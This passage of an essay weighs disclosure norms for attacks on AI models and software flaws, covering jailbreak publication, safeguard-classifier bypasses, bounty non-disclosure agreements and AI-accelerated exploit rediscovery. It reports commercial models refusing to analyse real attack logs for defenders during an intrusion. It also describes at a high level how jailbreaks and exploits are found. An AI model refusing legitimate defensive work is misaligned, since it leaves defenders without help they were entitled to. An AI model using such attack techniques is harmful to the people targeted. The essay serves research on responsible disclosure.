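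Shevlane and Dafoe also propose judging whole strands of research instead of single papers. This would account for the cumulative effect of papers that each add little. It is arguably also fairer to researchers who publish attacks, because a strand includes the defences that other people built on earlier attacks, which can't be credited to any single attack paper.

### From misusing AI to attacking it

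Shevlane and Dafoe wrote mainly about people who misuse a working AI system, as a propagandist might have used GPT-2, whereas attack papers are about making a system fail. Their points about attackers still apply almost unchanged, because the Goldilocks zone and the field-wide question depend only on who could find an attack and who could use it.

The points about defenders apply less well to attack papers. No organisation could stop readers from being fooled by GPT-2's text, but the maker of a commercial chatbot can retrain the model or put a safeguard classifier in front of it. A jailbreak of such a chatbot is therefore more like a software bug than GPT-2 was, though how well these repairs work is disputed. An open-weight model is more like the locks, since its maker can't change the copies that people have already downloaded. The tentative conclusion about AI research in general therefore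 can't be assumed to hold for attack papers, and the answer may well differ between two models with the same weakness.

Jailbreaks also differ from most software bugs in who is at risk. A flaw in a web browser endangers the browser's users, who can protect themselves by installing an update once the company fixes it. With a jailbreak, the user is the attacker, and the possible victims are strangers who may never have heard of the model and have nothing to update. Disclosure therefore does little to help the people at risk protect themselves, which is one of its usual benefits. Prompt injection is more like a browser flaw, because the user is typically the victim.

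### Do authors do the weighing?

Critics also complain that researchers who publish attacks say the benefits outweigh the risks without comparing the two. This complaint doesn't depend on whether publication favours attackers. Two recent audits give some idea of how common the practice is.

*Recognition Without Mitigation*, by Andreas Happe and Jürgen Cito, covers 54 papers from 2023 to 2026 whose main contribution is an AI agent that breaks into computer systems. Happe and Cito found 35 through a database of academic publications and added 19 preprints that cite either of two early papers in the field. They scored each paper on eleven points, including whether it mentions misuse, weighs harms against benefits, reports flaws to the companies concerned and advises defenders. They took the points from the Menlo Report, a statement of ethical principles that computer security researchers often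 cite, and from the 2026 rules of security conferences. Happe scored the papers and discussed difficult cases with Cito. Two AI models then scored the papers separately, and Happe and Cito reviewed every conflict.

Of the 54 papers, 57% recognised that somebody could misuse the work, but only 15% reported a concrete mitigation, such as restricting access to the tool or explaining how to defend against AI attackers in particular. While 44% mentioned both good and bad consequences, only four papers (7%) explicitly weighed them and stated a decision. Most papers (91%) described precautions that kept the agent from causing damage during the experiment, but those precautions don't prevent misuse by someone who later downloads the agent.

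In nine papers, researchers bypassed a model's safeguards so that it would help with hacking, and none of these papers reports telling the model's provider. Researchers on three other papers did contact providers about dangerous abilities they had seen. Happe and Cito suspect that researchers have come to regard bypassing safeguards as a normal by-product of the work. Some of the bypasses may also have been so well known that reporting them would have told the provider nothing new.

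Perhaps more surprisingly, they counted only eight papers that mentioned preparing defenders as a benefit. Another 39 pointed to a shortage of penetration testers, the people whom organisations hire to break into their systems and find weak points, or wanted to make such testing more widely available. Wider access to testing does help defenders, but attackers can use the same tools. This makes it more necessary to compare the two groups, which few of the papers did.

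The size of the gap depends on what counts as a mitigation. If general advice such as hardening a network counts, the share of papers with one rises from 15% to 33%. Happe and Cito note that such advice may be adequate, because the agents mostly used well-known attacks. Their most generous count, which also treats every unreleased tool as a deliberate precaution, reaches 70%. These papers also mostly use AI to attack other systems, so they are related to papers on attacking AI models but are mostly not examples of them.

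A more relevant study is *NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild*, in which Lent, Galinkin and colleagues (2025) examined 80 peer-reviewed papers from 2019 to 2024 on the security of language technology. The papers covered attacks, defences or both. The researchers found them by keyword search, and estimate that the sample covers at least 35% of such work at the field's main conferences. Of the 80 papers, 41 didn't discuss ethics. Only 37% mentioned misuse, and none reported coordinated disclosure.

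That zero is probably less serious than it looks, because in many of the papers researchers attacked small models they had trained themselves, or ageing public ones that may no longer be maintained. But researchers who attacked newer commercial models didn't report whether they had contacted the company. Lent and colleagues also see practical obstacles to doing so. Reviewers like experiments on many models, and writing to every maker takes personal effort that is harder to scale than the experiments.

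The two audits disagree about withholding code. Lent and colleagues found no usable code for 36% of the papers they audited, only a broken link, an empty repository or nothing, and they count this as a failure of public disclosure. They argue that attackers will always make time to rebuild an attack, while defenders are too busy. Happe and Cito treat withholding code for security reasons as a mitigation. An author who withheld code for that reason could get credit in one audit and be marked down in the other. Telling researchers to behave responsibly gives them little guidance until somebody settles whether the code helps attackers or defenders more.

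Researchers may have considered the ethics of their work without writing about it. Both audits cover only what authors wrote, so they would miss emails to a company or weeks of argument with colleagues. Happe and Cito say that they pass no judgement on conduct. Papers also leave out plenty that has nothing to do with ethics. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025) checked 72 papers on language models and security for nine common methodological problems, found at least one in every paper, and reported that authors had discussed only 15.7% of the problems present. It interprets this as a sign that most authors hadn't noticed the problems, which is less comforting than if they had run out of space. Readers who are asked to trust that the benefits outweigh the risks can still assess only the reasons given in the paper.

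Writing down the reasons for and against publishing doesn't guarantee that they will affect the decision. In *"TL;DR:" Out-of-Context Adversarial Text Summarization and Hashtag Recommendation*, Jachim, Sharevski and Pieroni (2021) dismissed the usual defence of disclosure as boilerplate. They instead applied Shevlane and Dafoe's factors to their own tool, which summarises news articles with a political slant. They judged that attackers could easily build something similar and that there was no obvious patch, since warning labels on social media can backfire. They conceded that the tool might have a slight "offensive bias", but published it anyway, partly because it would inform defenders of a new threat. Yet they had just written that it would hardly alarm anyone, because quoting people out of context is an old and familiar trick. Writing the reasons down was still useful, because it lets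 readers see where the argument is weak.

### What careers and conferences reward

The preference for attacks over defences, which gives authors a career reason to publish attacks, seems stronger at some conferences than at others. Among the papers Zhang counted, attacks outnumbered defences by 3.5 to 1 at USENIX Security, by 3 to 1 at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, and by even more at the main computer vision conferences. Defences slightly outnumbered attacks at NeurIPS and ICML, two of the leading AI conferences.

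Zhang's explanation is partly about reputation. Researchers see the discovery of a weakness as a lasting insight even after the weakness is fixed, but they expect a defence to last only until the next attack breaks it. Defences can also require changes to hardware or running products, which are hard for universities to make.

These incentives make it less likely that publishing an attack will bring in many people to work on a fix, which is one of Shevlane and Dafoe's conditions. If another attack is the surest way to publish again, a new jailbreak may lead to more jailbreaks than defences. This doesn't show that any particular attack paper does harm. Zhang adds that researchers often test attacks under favourable conditions, which makes the threats look worse than they are. An exaggerated attack helps attackers less than the paper suggests, but it may lead defenders to work on the wrong problem.

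Zhang doesn't want fewer attack papers, and takes seriously the reply that a young field has to map the threats before it can defend against them. That is plausible for new kinds of systems, but less so where researchers have catalogued attacks for years. The gap also widened between 2017 and 2022, when one might have expected it to close. But the published record may exaggerate the imbalance, because companies have good reasons to keep their defences private.

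Some security conferences now require authors to explain their ethical reasoning. Happe and Cito compared the 2026 rules of six conferences and found that all six conferences reserve the right to reject a paper over ethics. USENIX Security has the most detailed requirements. Every paper must include an ethics section that identifies who could be affected, weighs the harms, explains the decision to go ahead, and lists either mitigations or the remaining risks. The IEEE Symposium also requires an ethics section in every paper, but is less specific about what it must contain. NDSS tells authors to anticipate the negative consequences of both doing the research and publishing it. Four of the six conferences call for coordinated disclosure where it applies. EuroS&P and AsiaCCS devote only a sentence or two to ethics.

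Only 37% of the 54 papers had a separate ethics section, so most would have failed the two strictest sets of rules. Most also predate those rules, so the figure is more a baseline than a count of violations. Happe and Cito doubt that the rules will close the gap, because an author can satisfy most of them by describing possible harms without preventing any. They would rather conferences ask whether authors are releasing code and how they are helping defenders. Those questions would probably do more than another paragraph on dual use, though reviewers would need a way to tell useful advice from filler.

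The rules also miss much of the literature. Zhang counted more attack papers from AI conferences than from security ones, and a rejected author can still post a preprint or a blog post. None of the requirements that Happe and Cito list makes researchers consider what would happen if every group in the field made the same choice, a question Shevlane and Dafoe raise. Conference organisers are among the few people who could hold more than one author to the answer.

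## The case for publishing the finding and withholding the details

An author who has found an attack can release it selectively, by publishing the finding and either withholding the details that make the attack easy to use or giving them only to vetted people. In terms of the opening model, the goal is to keep most of *r*, the share of harm that new defences prevent, while holding *u2*, the newcomers' chance of success, close to zero.

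The benefit of withholding details depends on *c*, the share of would-be attackers who would have the attack anyway. Take 100 would-be attackers again, each with a 50% chance of success once they have the full attack, and suppose that newcomers who get only an outline succeed 5% of the time. If 20 would have the attack anyway, 50 attacks succeed after full publication and 14 after selective release, before any new defences. Suppose the outline lets defenders prevent 30% of the harm. Full publication then does better only if the details raise that share above 80%. If 80 attackers would have the attack anyway, 50 attacks succeed after full publication and 41 after selective release, and the details need to raise the share prevented only to about 43%. Withholding details is therefore most useful for attacks that few others would find, and it can do more harm than good for attacks that already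 circulate.

### The UK institute's reasons

In February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published an attack on safeguard classifiers, the separate models that screen requests or answers and block harmful ones. At least six weeks before publication, the institute told the two companies whose systems it had attacked about the attack. Both reproduced it with the institute and were working on mitigations when the paper appeared. The paper leaves out significant details of the algorithm, and the institute released no code or working attack strings. The paper's impact statement contains an unusually full case for this selective release.

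Six weeks is about half of what Project Zero normally gives software makers, and the companies may not have finished a fix. But the institute's first reason for publishing was that no patch would remove the weakness, because the attack exploits fundamental properties of classifier-based defences. If so, waiting for a complete fix would have meant waiting indefinitely. A private report to two companies would also not have reached people who use such classifiers for purposes other than stopping jailbreaks.

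The institute also found that an effective defence has to look for patterns across many interactions, not just judge each one separately. A company can act on that without knowing how to carry out the attack, so the finding supports publishing the outline but not the details.

The institute's remaining reason was that sophisticated attackers were probably exploring similar approaches already. That is less consistent with its report that the attack was difficult to rebuild. If an idea is easy to think of but hard to make work, an outline tells capable attackers little, and withholding the details hinders other attackers. But in that case, knowing that attackers are exploring the idea is only weak evidence that they would soon have a working attack. The institute judged that the benefit of alerting defenders outweighed "the marginal risk of informing attackers".

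### Testing whether readers can rebuild it

Authors who withhold details usually just assert that this makes misuse harder. The institute tested this by watching experienced research engineers try to implement the attack from the public paper. It concluded that reproducing successful attacks on real systems would take substantial further research and development.

This is a rare direct measurement of uplift. Most attack papers infer uplift from how simple the method seems or how many similar papers exist. Authors are poor judges of simplicity because they already know the steps they left out. The engineers instead worked from the same document that attackers would get. Because the test applies to one version of a paper, an author can run it before publication, cut more details if readers succeed too easily, and test again.

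The institute doesn't report how many engineers took part, how long they had or whether they could use AI tools. The number of engineers affects how much we could learn if they all failed. Even if 63% of such engineers could rebuild the attack, a group of three would all fail one time in twenty. The same is true for a group of ten if 26% could rebuild it, and for a group of thirty if about 10% could. A handful of failures suggests that rebuilding the attack is not easy, but can't show that hardly anyone could do it.

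Withholding an attack's details may stop working once a single team reconstructs it. If 100 teams try and each has a 5% chance, the chance that at least one succeeds is over 99%. Everyone has the attack if that team posts its code, but most of the protection survives if the team keeps the attack to itself, as a criminal group might.

The missing time limit makes "substantial" hard to interpret, since it could mean two weeks of work or a year. A motivated attacker may also persist where an engineer on a short assignment would give up. And there was apparently no comparison group of engineers who tried without the paper. That matters little if the readers got nowhere, because the paper can't have helped them much. But if some of them made progress, they might have done so without it.

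### Deciding which details to withhold

*ADVERSA*, the study of long conversations, withholds the prompts that worked, though its author offers them on request to researchers who want to replicate the results. Almost everything else is public, including a model fine-tuned to write attacks. The author trained that model because GPT-4 refused about 85% of requests to write attacks in preliminary tests. Only four of the 15 conversations ended in a jailbreak, so the study withholds a few successful prompts but releases a tool for writing more. This is an odd choice, because withholding prompts is less useful when readers can easily generate similar ones from what is published. The tool is unreliable and needs expensive hardware, however, so it may not help attackers much.

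MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, has more systematic rules. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends basing release decisions on how severe a weakness is, how well it transfers to other models, how far an attacker could scale it up and whether anyone can patch it. MLCommons treats every disclosure as irreversible and judges it by the worst realistic harm instead of the typical one. It also asks whether attackers are limited by a lack of information or a lack of material resources.

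The rules cover results as well as prompts. A table ranking models by how readily they help with weapons would show attackers where to start, so for weapons of mass harm MLCommons expects never to publish anything more detailed than figures pooled across all models. It examined child sexual exploitation just as closely, but there it expects to publish results for each model once it can attach margins of error. Child-safety experts had advised that these results would help organisations that respond to such abuse. The two decisions seem to differ because somebody had identified defenders who could use the child-safety results.

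MLCommons counts weaknesses that nobody can patch as more dangerous to reveal, while the UK institute gave the lack of a patch as a reason to publish. Both can be right, because the lack of a patch strengthens the case for publishing the finding and for withholding the details. Defenders need to know about the weakness so they can plan around it, but working prompts would also stay useful to attackers for longer.

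A jailbreak's severity can also fall over time. Anthropic has proposed a shared severity scale for jailbreaks that unlock help with hacking. IT Brief New Zealand reported that, under this scale, a technique is severe only if it goes beyond what is widely available or materially reduces the expertise, time or resources needed for a harmful task. One example is Log4Shell, a flaw in widely used logging software. A model that found it before it was disclosed would have given attackers a major advantage, but finding it now gives them nothing because ordinary scanners can do the same. Authors who withhold details can therefore reconsider later, which they can't do once the details are public.

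Some papers set a date for releasing the details they withhold. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026), on systems in which AI agents make purchases, appeared during a 90-day embargo without exploits or exact code locations, which were due to follow in October. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (2026) describes a public test harness whose attack suites stay private until the archival version of the paper is out. That date depends on a publisher's schedule, so defenders won't necessarily be ready by then. A date that allows time for repairs is better, but only if someone makes them. In the commerce case, Google declined the reports under its reward programme, and the other two makers had not responded when the preprint appeared.

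### Vetted access in biology

The most elaborate example of selective release comes from research on DNA synthesis. Companies that make DNA to order screen requests for sequences that could produce dangerous proteins. Microsoft's *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (2025) reports that researchers used AI to redesign such proteins and that thousands of the redesigned versions got past the screening. One of the researchers, Beal, whose team makes a screening program, told The Tech (2025) that he had entered 10,000 versions of one toxin and that the program caught almost nothing. A team from several sectors then developed and deployed better screening algorithms, and *Science* published the findings in October 2025.

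IBBIS, an international biosecurity organisation, holds the sensitive data and software, which are withheld from the public. An endowment pays it to store the material and run the sharing programme permanently, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal had formally endorsed handling hazardous information through tiered access, which gives different readers different levels of access. The Tech reports that *Science* first rejected the paper as too vague to reproduce, and that access is now decided case by case.

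Having an endowed organisation store the details solves some problems with making them "available on request" from authors, who change jobs, stop answering email and have little practice in checking who is asking. But few research groups could pay for such an arrangement. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), which discusses proposals to restrict biological AI tools by risk, points out that developers have few resources to carry out vetting. Permanent storage would also be excessive for most jailbreaks, because their exact prompts may stop working within months.

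### Bounties that require silence

Company bounty programmes withhold more than any of these schemes. In July 2026 OpenAI turned its bounty for biological jailbreaks into an ongoing private programme and doubled the top reward, but still required a non-disclosure agreement (OpenAI, 2026). In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) quote the terms of Anthropic's equivalent programme, which forbid participants to disclose "any jailbreaks/vulnerabilities (even resolved ones)" without express consent. They accept that early disclosure could cause serious harm, but argue that agreements this broad protect companies' reputations more than the public.

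Keeping the details of a fixed jailbreak secret can still have some security value, since they may help someone find a variant. That would justify withholding the prompts, but it would hardly justify hiding that the jailbreak existed. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also find it unclear whether the agreement lets a participant warn a second company whose model has the same weakness. If it doesn't, the agreement is most harmful for the jailbreaks that work on the most models.

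Under these terms the public doesn't learn even the finding, and announcing that the programme exists is a poor substitute. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) similarly argues that announcing only that an AI company had an outside review provides very limited accountability, and that people may wrongly take the announcement as evidence that the company's practices are adequate.

Outside the companies, Britain's cybersecurity agency and the AI Security Institute considered bounties potentially useful, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. Bounties may also keep some people who find jailbreaks from selling them on a black market, a risk Anthropic has raised.

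Barton-Cooper and Gleave would keep non-disclosure agreements but narrow them. Full prompts and harmful outputs would stay confidential, but researchers could describe their work in general terms after a fix or a set period, and could tell governments and other affected companies. Anthropic already runs a similar programme for hacking-related jailbreaks of its Fable 5 model. Anyone can report one without a non-disclosure agreement, publish after coordinating the timing and tell other companies, though the programme pays nothing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute this openness to outside pressure, because the US government had reportedly suspended access to the model days after its launch. Another reason may be that published details are more useful for defending software than for defending against biological weapons.

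### Cryptography in 2026

Whether to withhold the details of an attack depends heavily on whether anyone uses the system, as recent discoveries about encryption show. In July 2026 Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a candidate American standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers. The attack effectively halved the strength of HAWK's keys, and the designers withdrew it the next day. Withholding the details would have protected almost nobody, because HAWK had not been deployed, and the people choosing a standard needed convincing evidence against it.

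Anthropic's November papers on lattices, the mathematics behind several newer encryption standards, were a harder case. The Record reported that one paper described a new attack and three supported the security of some lattice systems. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found that the attack did not break the current American standards but expected the attack to improve. Attackers can build on the published version, but designers can also use it to measure how much safety margin remains while the standards still hold.

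Other discoveries, about cryptography already in use, stayed unpublished. The same week, they led American officials to urge a faster switch to newer methods, although the officials saw no "immediate and widespread threat". Britain's cybersecurity agency told The Record that these discoveries were separate from Anthropic's. A warning without details can work here because replacements already exist, and organisations can install them without understanding the attack. But they have to trust that the switch is urgent, and may not know which systems to replace first.

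### The costs of withholding

Other researchers can't check an attack if its details are withheld. *Science* evidently worried about this with the protein paper, and *PAST2HARM* (2026), Mukhopadhyay's paper on past-tense jailbreaks, treats a reproducible attack as part of making a testable claim. Private checks can replace some of this outside testing. Both companies reproduced the UK institute's attack, and their confirmation is fairly credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate a weakness in its own product. MLCommons keeps its prompts, responses and scores for authorised auditors, and one member organisation has reviewed the attack implementations. In cryptography, someone who finds an attack can often prove that it works by solving a public challenge, without revealing the method. These checks establish that a finding is real, but they don't let outsiders improve on it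 or test new defences against it.

Vetting is supposed to let those outsiders in, but it tends to favour people with an institution or personal contacts. OpenAI invited a vetted list of trusted testers to its earlier biological bounty, alongside new applicants. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they needed personal contacts at AI companies to get their findings noticed. An independent organisation with published criteria would vet people more fairly than an author or a company, though it would still have to turn some away on little evidence.

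Defenders may also need access sooner than anyone can vet them. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) describes how Hugging Face investigated an intrusion by an autonomous AI agent in July 2026. Its team wanted AI models to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker events, but commercial models refused requests that contained real attack commands. The team finished the work with an open-weight model on its own machines. The refusals came from automatic safeguards rather than a decision about a paper, but the effect was similar because a restriction aimed at attackers blocked a defender's requests during an emergency. Approving likely defenders in advance would help if someone can predict who they will be.

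Secrecy can also let companies put off repairs. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* states that its findings were not being released for now, to give companies time, yet Google never replied to the two reports the researchers had sent through its Gemini product. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper told the company now called SpaceXAI about a jailbreak that worked across many kinds of harmful request, and received only an automated response. Only 18% of the AI companies that Piao and colleagues examined explicitly mentioned AI-related risks in their disclosure policies, so many people who find flaws can't tell whether a company would consider their report relevant.

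Tying publication to a fix makes this worse. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) describes Chinese regulations that forbid researchers from publishing details of a software flaw before a fix is available, or sharing them with overseas organisations other than the product's maker. A maker that never produces a fix can keep the details from the public indefinitely. The government still learns of the flaw, because makers must report it to a ministry within two days.

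A fixed deadline prevents indefinite delay but may expire before anyone has solved the problem. By 2 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) had disclosed 5,087 flaws found by its models to open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about 12%. Anthropic publishes the details of a flaw once its disclosure period ends, so *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* gives reasons for shortening or extending that period. For an attack on an AI model, an author could publish the finding on a fixed date and decide about the details separately. That would pressure the company without giving attackers a working tool.

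Capable AI models may make withholding details less effective. One researcher and a model found the HAWK attack in 60 hours, for about $100,000, after human experts had missed it in two years of review. A model that can discover such an attack from scratch may need only an outline to reconstruct one, and in ordinary software the rumour of a bug can be enough for an AI agent to find it. Withholding would then mainly stop people who can't afford the computing time or can't get a model to do the work.

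Some details are harder than others to reconstruct by reasoning. If finding a working prompt took many attempts against a live system, a model may have to repeat them, and the company may notice. Withholding a clever step in an algorithm gives much weaker protection. An author can test whether the missing details can be rebuilt by giving the draft to a strong AI agent as well as the human engineers, and can repeat the test when better models appear. Even if the test rebuilds nothing in February 2026, a reader may be able to rebuild the details in December, when the paper is already public and the author can no longer remove anything from it.

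## What computer security learned about disclosure

The debate about disclosure in computer security began with companies that ignored reports of flaws in their products. A company had little reason to pay to fix a flaw its customers had never heard of, so supporters of full disclosure wanted to publish the details to pressure it to act. They also thought customers who knew enough to tell whether their own set-up was at risk could often protect themselves before a fix existed, for instance by switching off a feature.

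Software companies objected that publishing a flaw before a fix exists gives attackers a working method while most customers can do nothing about it. The objection is strong if the company would have fixed the flaw anyway, but weak if it would have left it unfixed for years. The person who found the flaw usually can't tell in advance which the company would do.

Coordinated disclosure with a fixed deadline is a compromise between publishing a flaw immediately and keeping it secret. A company that works quickly can fix the flaw before the details are published, but they come out on a known date even if it does nothing. From 2021, Google's Project Zero gave companies up to 90 days to fix a flaw and another 30 for the fix to reach users. The best length for the deadline depends on how fast companies can fix flaws and how likely someone else is to find the same flaw in the meantime, both of which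 AI has changed.

Supporters of disclosure also disagreed about how much to publish. Byrden (2004), in *more on A Model for when Disclosure Helps Security*, complained that a new academic article seemed to assume that disclosure means publishing "every last detail", and said that supporters of disclosure did not recommend this. Some supporters of full disclosure did, but the idea behind selective release is more than twenty years old.

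### Two slogans about secrecy

In *New paper on Security and Obscurity* (2004), Peter Swire, a law professor at Ohio State University, told the Full Disclosure mailing list that his article began from two clichés. Computer security experts say that "there is no security through obscurity", meaning that hiding how a system works doesn't make it safe, while soldiers and spies say that "loose lips sink ships". Swire asked how disclosure could both improve security and harm it. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), an admiring blog post, reports that he called the two camps "open source" and "military" and traced their disagreement to different assumptions.

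Swire listed the factors that make secrecy more or less useful and rated each as high or low, without numbers. One factor is how much an attacker learns from each attack. An attacker can buy a copy of a program and fail to break it a thousand times at home, learning a little about its defences each time. Hiding those defences therefore delays the attacker only briefly, so publishing them does little harm. Troops crossing a minefield learn much less from each attempt and risk being killed, so the army that laid the mines should keep its map secret.

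This helps explain why people in software came to favour openness, and why that preference may not carry over to other fields, as Shevlane and Dafoe later warned about AI. The rankings are less useful when the factors conflict. For example, a chatbot's user can try many prompts and learn from each refusal, but the prompts run on the company's machines, so the company can notice the attempts and close the account.

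Swire concluded that computer security did not necessarily differ from physical security. Aitel (2004), who worked at the security company Immunity, replied by asking, "Do you know if you got hacked today?" People notice when someone steals a chair, but they may not notice when someone copies a file, because the original is still there. Aitel thought this made the two kinds of security completely different. That seems too strong, since spies also copy paper documents without anyone noticing. But undetected attacks are a good reason to distrust any count of attacks on computers, including the ones below, because the count leaves them out.

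### Does finding flaws pay?

Another dispute in 2004 was about whether researchers should look for flaws at all. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, Rescorla asked what the effort spent on finding and patching them had achieved. If it worked, software should improve noticeably as fewer flaws remain. Rescorla found no substantial improvement in the data, and could not rule out that people keep finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for years.

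In a mailing-list discussion, Rescorla pointed out that a flaw a well-meaning researcher finds and keeps secret causes no break-ins unless attackers also find it or somebody discloses it. Suppose a program has 10,000 flaws, all equally easy for an attacker to find. Fixing one barely changes the attacker's prospects, but announcing it gives the attacker a ready-made method to use against everyone who hasn't installed the fix. If the program has only 20 flaws, fixing one removes a twentieth of them, and other people are much more likely to find the same one.

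Critics disputed the premise that rediscovery is rare. On the Bugtraq mailing list, Cramer (2004) objected that Rescorla had derived a very low chance of rediscovery from the large number of bugs in software. Another critic said that, in his experience, the bugs he found were often ones other people were likely to find. That is plausible, because researchers use similar tools and look in similar places, so they can all find the same few dozen flaws in a program that contains thousands. Rescorla accepted that rediscovery was an open question that needed more study.

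In *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, Ozment examined both questions using records from the operating system OpenBSD. His data suggested that the supply of flaws does decline. When he and a colleague repeated the analysis on a larger data set, the decline started later and was slower than he had first estimated. So bug-hunting probably does improve software, though in OpenBSD's case the improvement took a long time to show.

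### The chance that someone else finds it

Rediscovery matters to both arguments because it determines what silence achieves. Suppose other people find a given flaw at a constant average rate of λ times a year, independently of the first finder. The chance that at least one of them finds it within *T* years is then

1 − e^(−λ*T*)

The table shows how much this depends on the rate of rediscovery. The rates are illustrative. The lowest assumes that rediscovery is rare, and the highest assumes that many people run capable AI models over the same code.

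| Rate of rediscovery (λ) | Within 30 days | Within 60 days | Within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.06 a year | 0.5% | 1.0% | 1.5% |
| 0.5 a year | 4% | 8% | 12% |
| 2 a year | 15% | 28% | 39% |

At the lowest rediscovery rate, a finder can keep a flaw quiet for three months with almost no risk that someone else will find it. At the highest rate, that risk is about 40%, and cutting the wait to 30 days lowers it to 15%.

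Publishing a flaw is easier to justify when others would rediscover it quickly. Suppose an attacker who finds a flaw soon passes it to the others, and everyone who has it is equally likely to succeed. Over a year, the expected share of attackers who would have the attack anyway (*c*) is about 0.06 at the lowest rediscovery rate and 0.86 at the highest. To justify publication, new defences must therefore prevent 94% of the harm in the first case and only 14% in the second.

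A higher rediscovery rate also shortens the defender lead time, the time defenders have to act on a flaw before attackers can use it. The average wait until someone else finds the flaw is 1/λ, which is nearly 17 years at the lowest rate and six months at the highest. Faster rediscovery therefore makes "attackers would get it anyway" more believable, but it also makes it harder for defenders to benefit from the warning.

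The formula is too pessimistic because many people who rediscover a flaw are defenders. If one finder in ten is malicious, a rate of 2 a year means 0.2 malicious discoveries a year, and the chance of one within 90 days drops from 39% to about 5%. A single average also doesn't show how much flaws differ. If half of them had a rate of 4 and the other half were practically impossible to find, the average would still be 2, but the chance of anyone rediscovering a randomly chosen flaw within 90 days would be 31%, not 39%.

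There don't seem to be good measurements of λ for current models, but there are signs that it has risen. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) describes two serious flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs many websites. The security firm Calif found one of them with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and another firm, Wiz, independently found both. Wiz had also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with other tools, according to a timeline on Simon Willison's blog (Willison, 2026). Two teams that give the same code to the same model are likely to find some of the same flaws, which is a modern version of the overlap that Rescorla's critics described.

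Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding software flaws with its Claude models, provides weaker evidence. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that somebody had patched before Anthropic reported them. Anthropic's public ledger marked 202 flaws as fixed at the time. The ledger also lists more than 1,600 duplicates, but that total doesn't show how often other people found the same flaws, because many of the duplicates matched Anthropic's own other findings, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

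### New deadlines

In November 2026, two of the best-known finders of software flaws shortened their disclosure deadlines within three days of each other. In *Policy and Disclosure*, Silvanovich (2026) announced that Project Zero would drop the extra 30 days it had allowed for users to install a fix. In nearly all cases, it now publishes the details of a flaw 90 days after reporting it to the company, down from as many as 120. The period will drop to 60 days on 2 February 2027 and to 30 on 3 January 2028.

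Silvanovich's argument about the extra 30 days concerns the patch gap, the time between the release of a fix and its installation by users. An attacker can compare the software before and after a fix to work out what was wrong. This used to take skill and time, so withholding the written explanation protected users who were slow to update. AI models have made it so quick that Silvanovich calls assuming zero time between patch and exploit "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". If so, the extra 30 days hid the details mainly from defenders.

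Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortens the company's disclosure window from 90 days to 30 for the more serious flaws and 45 for the rest, starting with reports made in January 2027. Anthropic writes that the old norms were based on the assumptions that people fix flaws at human speed and that independent rediscovery is unlikely, and that neither still holds. Models can help write fixes, and a flaw that one model can find is increasingly likely to be found by someone using another. Anthropic says it is seeing more rediscovery but doesn't give a rate.

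The two policies differ on the patch gap. Anthropic will still wait 30 days after a patch before sharing full technical details, down from 45. This wait protects nobody if every attacker can reconstruct a flaw from its patch within minutes, but if some still need the explanation, it keeps *u2*, the newcomers' chance of success, lower for another month. The exploitation figures below suggest that zero is a sensible assumption for a company planning its defences, but a poor description of what most attackers do with most flaws.

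Anthropic and Project Zero also treat severity differently. Anthropic gives companies less time for serious flaws, presumably because each week of exposure does more harm. Project Zero reports only flaws with substantial severity and gives them all the same deadline, reasoning that severity affects how much harm a flaw does, not how likely attackers are to find it. That is true, but a finder who cares about total harm needs to consider both severity and the likelihood of discovery.

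Project Zero also had a practical reason for publishing on a set date. It now finds several flaws a week in products where it once found a few a year, and it used to exchange several messages with a company about whether each one was really fixed. With a set date, the two sides don't have to agree on that. Quick companies also get an odd benefit, since one that ships a fix on day 20 currently has another 70 days before Project Zero publishes the details.

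### When a hint is enough

A case from August 2026 suggests that even a short, well-kept embargo may fail. Anil Madhavapeddy, a Cambridge computer scientist who helps maintain the OCaml compiler, publicly shared a security fix so that other developers could discuss it. Willison says this discussion normally takes a few days, with a release within a week or two. Within about ten minutes of the fix being shared, Madhavapeddy's website was receiving probes for the same kind of flaw.

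Madhavapeddy then found that his own AI agents could find the exploit "just by knowing roughly what it was about". *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes Madhavapeddy's conclusion that open-source projects will have to change how they respond to security problems. According to the newsletter tl;dr sec, Claude Fable refused the task, but DeepSeek V4 Pro wrote a working exploit in under a minute from a vague description.

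The ten-minute figure is the weaker evidence. The probes followed a public fix, which reveals far more than a rumour does, and some of the timing may be coincidence because automated scanners try common attacks on websites all the time. The test with the agents is more worrying, though it covers one flaw of a familiar kind and the tester already knew the answer. It is plausible that a hint helps so much, because an agent searching a large program without one has to consider every part of it and every kind of mistake. A sentence that names the part and the mistake removes most of that work.

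An embargo can also fail because someone who knows about the flaw reveals it by mistake. OpenAI has proposed a five-stage process for the most serious flaws, based on the PHP case. Distributors, hosting companies and governments would hear about a flaw before the public does, which would give them time to prepare, but every extra recipient could leak it. If 40 organisations each have a 1% chance of leaking something, the chance that at least one does is about a third. In the PHP case there was a leak, and Calif then published a video of its attack by mistake. According to the account that Willison reproduces, the video revealed only limited details but still sped up other people's work on exploits. Zorz quotes OpenAI's warning that "even limited details can reveal a vulnerability".

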